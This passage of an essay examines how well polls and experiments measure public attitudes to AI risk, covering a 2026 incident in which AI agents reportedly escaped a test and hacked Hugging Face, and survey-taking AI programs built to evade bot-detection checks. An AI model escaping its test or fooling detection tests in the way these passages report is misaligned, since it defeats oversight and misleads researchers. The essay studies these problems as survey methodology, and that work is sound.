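Jones began a new series in April 2024, surveying 11 new respondents from Prolific every day. They say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and he scores their answers from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the 30 days to 31 May 2026. His best estimate is that support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then fell by 0.98 points a year.

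Jones gives 95% intervals of only about ±0.05 for the two averages, which looks too narrow for about 330 answers. The spread implied by his comparison of men and women suggests intervals of about ±0.18. The fall is clear with either interval, and it began more than a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

Other surveys only partly agree. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI, especially those of young adults, worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement. Jones also finds the steepest decline among the young. But Pew's measure of concern hardly changed after 2023. Many people choose the middle answer to Pew's question, which may hide changes in opinion, and Jones's volunteers may not be typical of the country.

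If Jones's trend is real, it would distort a simple comparison of support before and after the July disclosure. At 0.98 points a year, average support would be about 0.25 points lower in the three months after the disclosure than in the three months before it, even if nobody had heard of the attack. With 1,000 people in each period, the margin of error is about 0.14 points, so a researcher who ignored the trend would mistake it for a statistically significant effect of the disclosure.

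The trend can also serve as a baseline. In June, before the attack, Jones predicted that average support would be +0.01 in December 2026. If December's figure is close to zero, the year's incidents will have had no visible effect on a decline that was already under way. A figure of −0.5 would suggest that something had sped up the decline.

### The Hugging Face attack and the September warnings

The attack became public in July 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That is a large rise, but the earlier survey took place more than a year and a half before the attack, so the anger could have grown steadily over that time or all at once in July.

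Two Reuters/Ipsos polls allow a closer before-and-after comparison for the September events. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow its progress. Reuters and Ipsos asked in August, and again in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who said it was rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the pollsters first asked the question in March.

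The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is 3.8 points, so opinion may not have moved. A rise of more than about 7 points is unlikely. Lack of awareness can't easily explain such a small change, because 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Some had probably seen only a headline, but even headlines changed answers slightly in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

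The question may also have been a poor way to detect the effect of these warnings. Coxon and Amodei described what AI could do in the future, and someone could believe them fully without thinking that AI is harming society now.

Other September polls found high concern but give little evidence of whether it had changed. Most Americans in the CBS News/YouGov poll of 16 to 18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but there seems to be no earlier CBS result for that question. But CBS News (2026) had already reported in May that a majority expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, as a majority had over the previous year. So the fear of job losses that CBS found in September was not a response to the summer's incidents.

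CNN's September poll has the same limitation. It found that 71% thought the federal government wasn't doing enough to oversee AI (Song, 2026, *Are You Worried Too?*). The nearest earlier result is from an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (The Brighter Side of News, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*). The research firm SSRS carried out both surveys, but the wording differed and the party results don't form a sensible pattern. The later figure is 8 points higher among Democrats and 10 points higher among Republicans, but 5 points lower among independents.

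Very high support in a poll after an event can also be mistaken for a reaction to it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, before the hacking, 86% of likely voters already wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems.

It is too early to measure the effect of the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. The AP-NORC poll in October found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but one poll can't show whether the accord helped or hurt him. It is also too early to know whether any change in September lasted.

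Pollsters could still repeat questions they asked earlier in the year. Between 31 March and 2 April, for instance, YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% felt concerned. Repeating these questions in the same way would measure how opinion changed across all the year's incidents, but not the effect of any one incident.

### Do incidents persuade people whom predictions don't?

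Many people who worry about AI expect a real accident to change minds more than any forecast. Engagious' dial tests give this idea some support, because the Hugging Face story seemed to make catastrophe more believable. The polls neither support nor refute it. The closest pair of readings, from August and September, measures the response to new warnings, not to the attack, which was already public when Reuters and Ipsos ran their August poll.

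Polls make it hard to compare the effects of incidents and predictions, because more people may have heard of one than the other. If an incident raises concern by 10 points among those who hear about it, but only 20% do, average concern rises by 2 points. If a prediction raises concern by just 3 points but reaches 69% of the public, the average also rises by about 2 points. The two would look equally persuasive in a poll, although the incident had more than three times the effect on each person it reached. This could easily be true of the Hugging Face attack, because most of Engagious' participants in August hadn't heard of it.

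Comparing people who have heard of an incident with people who haven't doesn't show whether the incident changed their opinions, because the two groups may already have differed before it happened.

People may also respond to what politicians say about an incident rather than to the incident itself. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, citing competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. Jones's data suggest that a similar partisan divide began long before the incidents. Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did from December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones speculates that people are more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in power. A Democrat who becomes more worried after the Hugging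 Face attack may therefore be reacting partly to Trump.

Comparing the parties before and after an event would help, but party membership can also change. If an incident leads some worried Republicans to call themselves independents, the remaining Republicans will look calmer even though nobody has become less worried.

The third difficulty is that events overlap with other news. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came within days of each other, while candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Someone angry about a higher electricity bill might tell a pollster that AI is bad for society without having any view on rogue agents. In Jones's survey, the odds that a written explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year. At least part of the growing opposition to AI therefore has a cause unrelated to incidents or predictions.

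An experiment could avoid all three difficulties if it were run while many people still know little about the attack. One group would read that experts had warned that AI agents might escape a test and hack another company. A second would read the same description, presented as a report of what happened in July 2026, and a third would read about something else. If the second group became more worried than the first, the likely reason would be that the attack had really happened. Researchers should first ask participants whether they have heard of the attack, because those who have will know that the prediction came true.

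A larger daily survey would be more useful for studying the next incident than another poll a month later. At 11 respondents a day, Jones needs about three months to collect 1,000 answers after an event, and several other events will have happened by then. He pays each person 30 cents plus a fee of about a third, so surveying 100 people would cost roughly $40 a day. That would provide 1,000 answers from the ten days before an incident and 1,000 from the ten days after it, enough to detect a change of about 6 points most of the time.

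## What can go wrong in experiments on AI attitudes

People may misread a question, and some participants may be software posing as people. Neither a larger sample nor random assignment fixes these problems, and some of them can make a warning about AI look more effective than it is.

### The question measures something else

Hoes and Gilardi noticed only after a study of 3,000 people that their "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact, and by then it was too late to repair the results. Researchers can often catch such faults sooner by asking about 20 people to think aloud while they answer a draft. If two people say "it could do that, but it won't" and one gives a high rating while the other gives a low one, the question needs rewriting.

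A condition in the wording can also change what an answer means. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience to estimate the risk assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Suppose a woman in the audience puts the risk at 50% in that case but at 10% if governments step in, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26%, but she should answer 50%. If the talk convinced her that governments would certainly act, her overall estimate would fall to 10%, but her answer would still be 50%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the condition may help explain why their audience's estimates were so much higher than those of AI researchers, who had answered without it. Asking for both the conditional and the overall estimate would solve this.

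### The answer format creates the result

In the AI Impacts poll, some people typed a probability, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. The button group gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, and the slider group changed their estimates much more often, in both directions.

Most people have never put a number on the risk of human extinction. They may think only that it is unlikely but possible, which could mean 2%, 10% or 20%, so the answer format influences which number they choose in a survey. One of the pollsters suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The format should matter little to someone who has already decided that the risk is 3%.

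When the survey repeats a question, people without a settled number have to choose one again. On a slider, they may aim for their earlier answer and miss, which looks like a change of mind. A typed answer such as 10% is easier to remember and repeat. Buttons that each cover a range should hide small changes, such as a move from 8% to 20% within the same range. But people who used buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, so many of the typed changes may have been large.

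When respondents use buttons to choose a range, researchers also have to convert that range into a single number. The midpoint of 5–25% is 15%, but AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, √(5 × 25), or about 11%. The researchers' choice of conversion can thus change an average estimate by several points.

A control group that answers twice in the same format solves most of the problem, because accidental slider movements will be about as common there as in the treatment group. Researchers can also assign the format at random to test whether their result depends on it.

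### Respondents guess the purpose

Participants who are asked about extinction right after reading five headlines about it can easily guess what the researchers expect, and this may change their answers (a demand effect). Researchers can measure how strongly participants respond to such expectations by telling a random half of them what the study is meant to find.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people change their answers to fit a study's hypothesis when they know it. They used five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 people. Some participants got a hint about the hypothesis, and others were told it in full. On average, neither changed the treatment effects. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect.

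A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggests that people may fail to help researchers confirm a hypothesis simply because they don't read carefully. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) largely answer this objection in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. Their 2,254 participants took in the hypothesis, since it changed what they thought the study was about, but it didn't detectably change their behaviour or attitudes.

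Other estimates are less reassuring. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately created demand in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds averaging 0.13 SD. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average of 0.21 SD, with wide variation. Mummolo and Peterson argue that laboratory participants pick up subtle cues from the researchers they meet, which can't happen in an online survey. That may explain part of the disagreement, and it means that their reassuring result doesn't apply to Kestin and Soares's event, where the speaker was in the room.

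de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from a review of the evidence that the likely impact is limited. For many experiments that is good enough. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024), even strong pressure in opposite directions didn't eliminate or reverse any of the effects tested. But warnings about AI tend to have small effects. If a warning appears to raise concern by 0.2 SD and 0.13 SD of that is politeness, the direction is right and the size is nearly three times too large.

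Giving the control group an irrelevant text (a placebo) doesn't remove a demand effect if only the warning about AI reveals the experiment's purpose. AI Impacts addressed this, perhaps by accident, by introducing its placebo, a text about music, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People who read it were under the same pressure to raise their risk estimates as other participants but had no real argument for doing so. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the music text at raising estimates, so politeness or chance could explain some of the increases.

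Behavioural outcomes help because acting takes more commitment than ticking a box. Most people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition never did, and someone who only wants to please a researcher probably won't give a campaign their real name.

### Chance produces the finding

Hoes and Gilardi's 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average at the 5% significance level if none of the messages had any effect. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%.

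The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 69 tests, a p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.276. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also hides many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is milder, because it aims only to limit the share of false positives among the results that researchers call significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If 0.004 is the fifth smallest of 69, it becomes 0.004 × 69 / 5 ≈ 0.055. (If a larger p-value ends up with a smaller adjusted value, the method uses that one instead.)

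Hoes and Gilardi must have used a milder correction than Bonferroni's. Theirs multiplied a p-value of 0.04 by about six and one of 0.27 by about two, whereas Bonferroni's would have multiplied both by the same number.

A better remedy is to run fewer tests. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their three studies, including belief in conspiracies and feelings towards AI. Researchers can measure that many outcomes and still name one or two in advance that they will use to judge whether the message worked.

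When samples are small, statistically significant results tend to overstate the true effect. Suppose a warning raises concern by 0.1 SD and a study has 100 people in each group. The standard error is √(2/100) ≈ 0.14 SD, so the estimate must exceed about 0.28 SD to be significant. Only about one study in ten would produce an estimate that large, and each of those estimates would be at least about 2.8 times the true effect.

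If journals and campaigners publish only those successes, readers will see several studies that each report an effect of about 0.34 SD and won't see the other nine-tenths. Nobody knows how many unpublished experiments on AI attitudes found no effect. Trial registers can help readers notice missing results. Bottan and Preuss registered their trial, for example, so readers will be able to tell if its results never appear. Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the data.

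### The respondents may not be people

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes surveys. For each survey he gave it an invented age, income, education and political party. It kept a record of its earlier answers and could type at human speed with plausible spelling mistakes. Running on OpenAI's model o4-mini, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It did not comply when asked to write code or recite the US Constitution, which would have revealed that it was a program. Completing a survey cost about 5 cents and might pay $1.50.

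Careless people who answer at random usually shrink a treatment effect, but Westwood's program produced a larger effect than human respondents had. In an experiment on whether people are more willing to attack a country if it isn't a democracy, the program guessed the hypothesis more than 84% of the time. Among human respondents in an earlier study, 50% supported attacking a non-democracy and 41% supported attacking a democracy, a difference of 9 points. In the program's answers, the figures were 57% and 23%, a difference of 34 points.

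Suppose a warning about AI has no effect on people, but 20% of the sample is software that exaggerates the expected effect by 34 points. The researchers would then find an effect of 0.2 × 34 = 6.8 points. This is a pessimistic case, since the program exaggerated the effect by only about 3 points in another experiment, on welfare.

Westwood showed what software can do but didn't measure how often people use it this way. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They chose five tests that caught commercial AI agents but that very few humans failed. One analysed typing, and two hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. They first tried the tests on 211 people in person, then on seven online platforms.

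| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 41.0% |

Each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, so their exact order is uncertain, and the result for Prolific did not differ significantly from that for people tested in person. Some failures will also have come from humans who pasted in text. But the contamination affected a measured attitude to AI, because respondents who failed the tests thought it much more ethical to use AI to complete surveys. They made Mechanical Turk's users look more tolerant of this than the people tested in person, and the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the respondents who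 failed.

A program built with full knowledge of the detection tests evaded them every time. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Such fraud loses money for now, but someone who wanted to distort a poll on AI regulation might accept the loss.

Real people who get help from a chatbot may be a more common problem. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Not all of them were using AI, but some answers were obviously AI-generated, including one in which the writer claimed not to experience confusion "in the same way humans do". When participants explain in writing why they fear or welcome AI, some of those explanations may also come from a chatbot.

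In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about contamination fail to distinguish three things: people who use a chatbot for help, people who hand a survey link to an agent, and agents that join a panel and take surveys with no human involved. They argue that the last is much harder because good panels check identities and watch for odd behaviour over time. This seems a fair criticism of Westwood's stronger language, and the low failure rate on Prolific supports it.

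Most large experiments on AI risk took place in 2023 and 2024, before ordinary users could easily have an AI agent fill in a survey, so this problem mostly affects newer studies. Researchers can screen for agents with several hidden tests, change the tests often and run them before showing participants any message. For important studies, they can recruit by post from a list of addresses, as Westwood suggests.

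### The sponsor has a stake in the answer

The dispute over survey software also illustrates sponsor bias. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. At a thirteenth source, Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16%. Two of the researchers work for Prolific, and outsiders can't test the tool. Westwood turned down an invitation to join the study. The reply to Westwood also has one author who works for Prolific and another who used to advise the company.

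A company that sells access to human respondents benefits if people believe those respondents are human. But Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, also found that Prolific did well and Mechanical Turk did badly. They found higher failure rates, perhaps because they counted anyone who failed even one of five tests. So the sponsor's main comparison held up, but its claim of almost no contamination depends on a tool that nobody else can check.

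Many studies of AI attitudes are funded or run by people with a stake in the result. Campaigners have paid for message tests, and Soares measured the effect of his own talk. Reanalysing the data can expose a mistake in the statistics but not a one-sided choice of texts. A stronger safeguard is to have two people choose the texts and questions together, one who expects the warning to work and one who doesn't.

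### Simulated respondents stand in for an audience

Some researchers deliberately replace respondents with language models. They give a model the age, sex and politics of a real or imagined person, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this thousands of times. A campaign could test a hundred warnings this way in an afternoon. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that Gallup has begun researching the technique.

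*Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites an encouraging early study in which language models reproduced people's answers about as accurately as the same people did two weeks later. But *Simulating Public Opinion* describes earlier work in which telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), simulated samples failed to reproduce human response patterns on political and non-political questions. Verasight, which published that report, sells surveys of real people, so it too has a stake in the results.

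Predicting what people think now is also easier than predicting how a new message will change their views. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review of clinical questionnaires, notes that simulated answers can vary less than human ones, and concludes that they can't replace human answers when measuring the response to a treatment. Less variation would make messages look more effective than they are when effects are measured in standard deviations (SD). A half-point rise in concern is 0.2 SD if human answers have an SD of 2.5, but 0.5 SD if simulated answers have an SD of 1.

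A worse problem is that a simulated audience could exaggerate the effect of every warning a campaigner wrote. Westwood's program exaggerated an effect in his experiment because it detected what the researcher expected. A model trained before July 2026 would also lack information about the Hugging Face attack unless someone supplied it. Simulated respondents may help researchers find confusing questions in a draft, but they should test messages on real people to find out which works.

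### The setting differs from real life

Kestin and Soares's audience had chosen to hear about AI and extinction. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, so the audience didn't represent even the university that hosted it. When an event like this has more applicants than seats, organisers could allocate the seats by lottery and survey the unsuccessful applicants as a control group. That would separate the talk's effect from other causes, but only for people who wanted to attend.

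Most survey experiments have the opposite problem, because they pay people to read something that many would never have opened. Suppose 20% of the public would choose to read a warning about AI. Reading it would raise their support for regulation by only 1 point, because they already know the arguments, but would raise everyone else's by 6. An experiment that makes everybody read it will find an average effect of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 points. If a newspaper prints it and only the 20% read it, national support will rise by 0.2 points. This may be one reason why Dubèl and colleagues found no detectable effect of negative news about ChatGPT on Dutch readers' expectations. Researchers can ask people which of several articles they would prefer, then assign one at random and compare the effects on those who wanted the warning and those who didn't.

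Campaigns also repeat their warnings, whereas Hoes and Gilardi showed each person five headlines once. Four warnings in a month might have four times the effect of one, or people might lose interest after the first. No published experiment on AI risk seems to have randomised the number of warnings people receive over several weeks.

Messages about AI also go out of date unusually quickly. In 2024, Menon and Zhang tested a forecast that transformative AI would arrive by 2026, and anyone who reads it now can judge whether it came true. Most participants in Haslberger and colleagues' 2023 experiment had little experience of ChatGPT, whereas a similar group in 2026 would have far more. A headline about AI escaping human control was a prediction in early 2024, but after the attack on Hugging Face it could report an actual event.

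If a 2026 study gets a different result from a 2024 study, the audience, the message or both may have changed. To tell which, researchers could randomly assign people in the same week of 2026 to read either the original 2024 text or an updated one. If the samples were similar in both years, comparing the original text's effect in 2024 and 2026 would show how the audience's response had changed. Comparing the two texts in 2026 would show what the update added.

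### A study that would avoid most of these faults

Suppose researchers want to know whether warnings about AI catastrophe have an effect that lasts a month, and whether four warnings do more than one. They could proceed as follows:

1. A supporter and a sceptic of such warnings choose the texts and questions together, test the questions on 20 people who think aloud, and submit the plan to a journal that will publish the study whatever it finds.
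2. The researchers recruit adults by post from randomly chosen addresses. A first survey on several subjects includes two main questions: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and how far people support a licensing law that would make AI services more expensive. The survey also contains hidden tests for software, and the researchers remove anyone who fails before assigning people to groups.
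3. Participants say which of several articles they would most like to read. The researchers then ignore this preference and assign them at random to three groups.
4. Everyone reads one article a week for four weeks. The placebo group reads four articles about other subjects, the single-warning group reads three of those and then a warning, and the repeated-warning group reads four warnings. The warnings come from a pool of twelve by different writers, so the result doesn't depend on one text.
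5. Four weeks after the last article, another survey on several subjects repeats the two main questions. It ends with a real petition for the licensing law, with a separate link for each group so that the researchers can count the signatures.

The delay and the unrelated questions make the experiment's purpose harder to guess. To check for a remaining demand effect, the researchers could ask the main questions in a separate survey of 3,200 people who have read none of the experiment's materials, and tell half of them that they expect high concern. Comparing the two halves would show how much being told this changes the answers, to within about 0.07 SD.

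Comparing each warning group with the placebo group on two questions takes four tests, so Bonferroni's correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Suppose the smallest effect worth detecting is 0.1 SD and people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the number of people who must finish in each group is

2 × (2.50 + 0.84)² / 0.1² × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1,140.

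If 40% drop out over the eight weeks, each group needs to start with 1,900 people, or 5,700 in all.

Even this study would probably miss the effect of a single article on support for the law. If the article still raised perceived risk by 0.1 SD after a month, and support rose by 0.3 SD for each 1 SD rise in perceived risk, the article would raise support by only 0.03 SD. Detecting that would take about 12,600 people per group at the end of the study. With 1,140, the 95% interval would be about 0.06 SD either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out an effect of 0.1 SD but not one of 0.03 SD.
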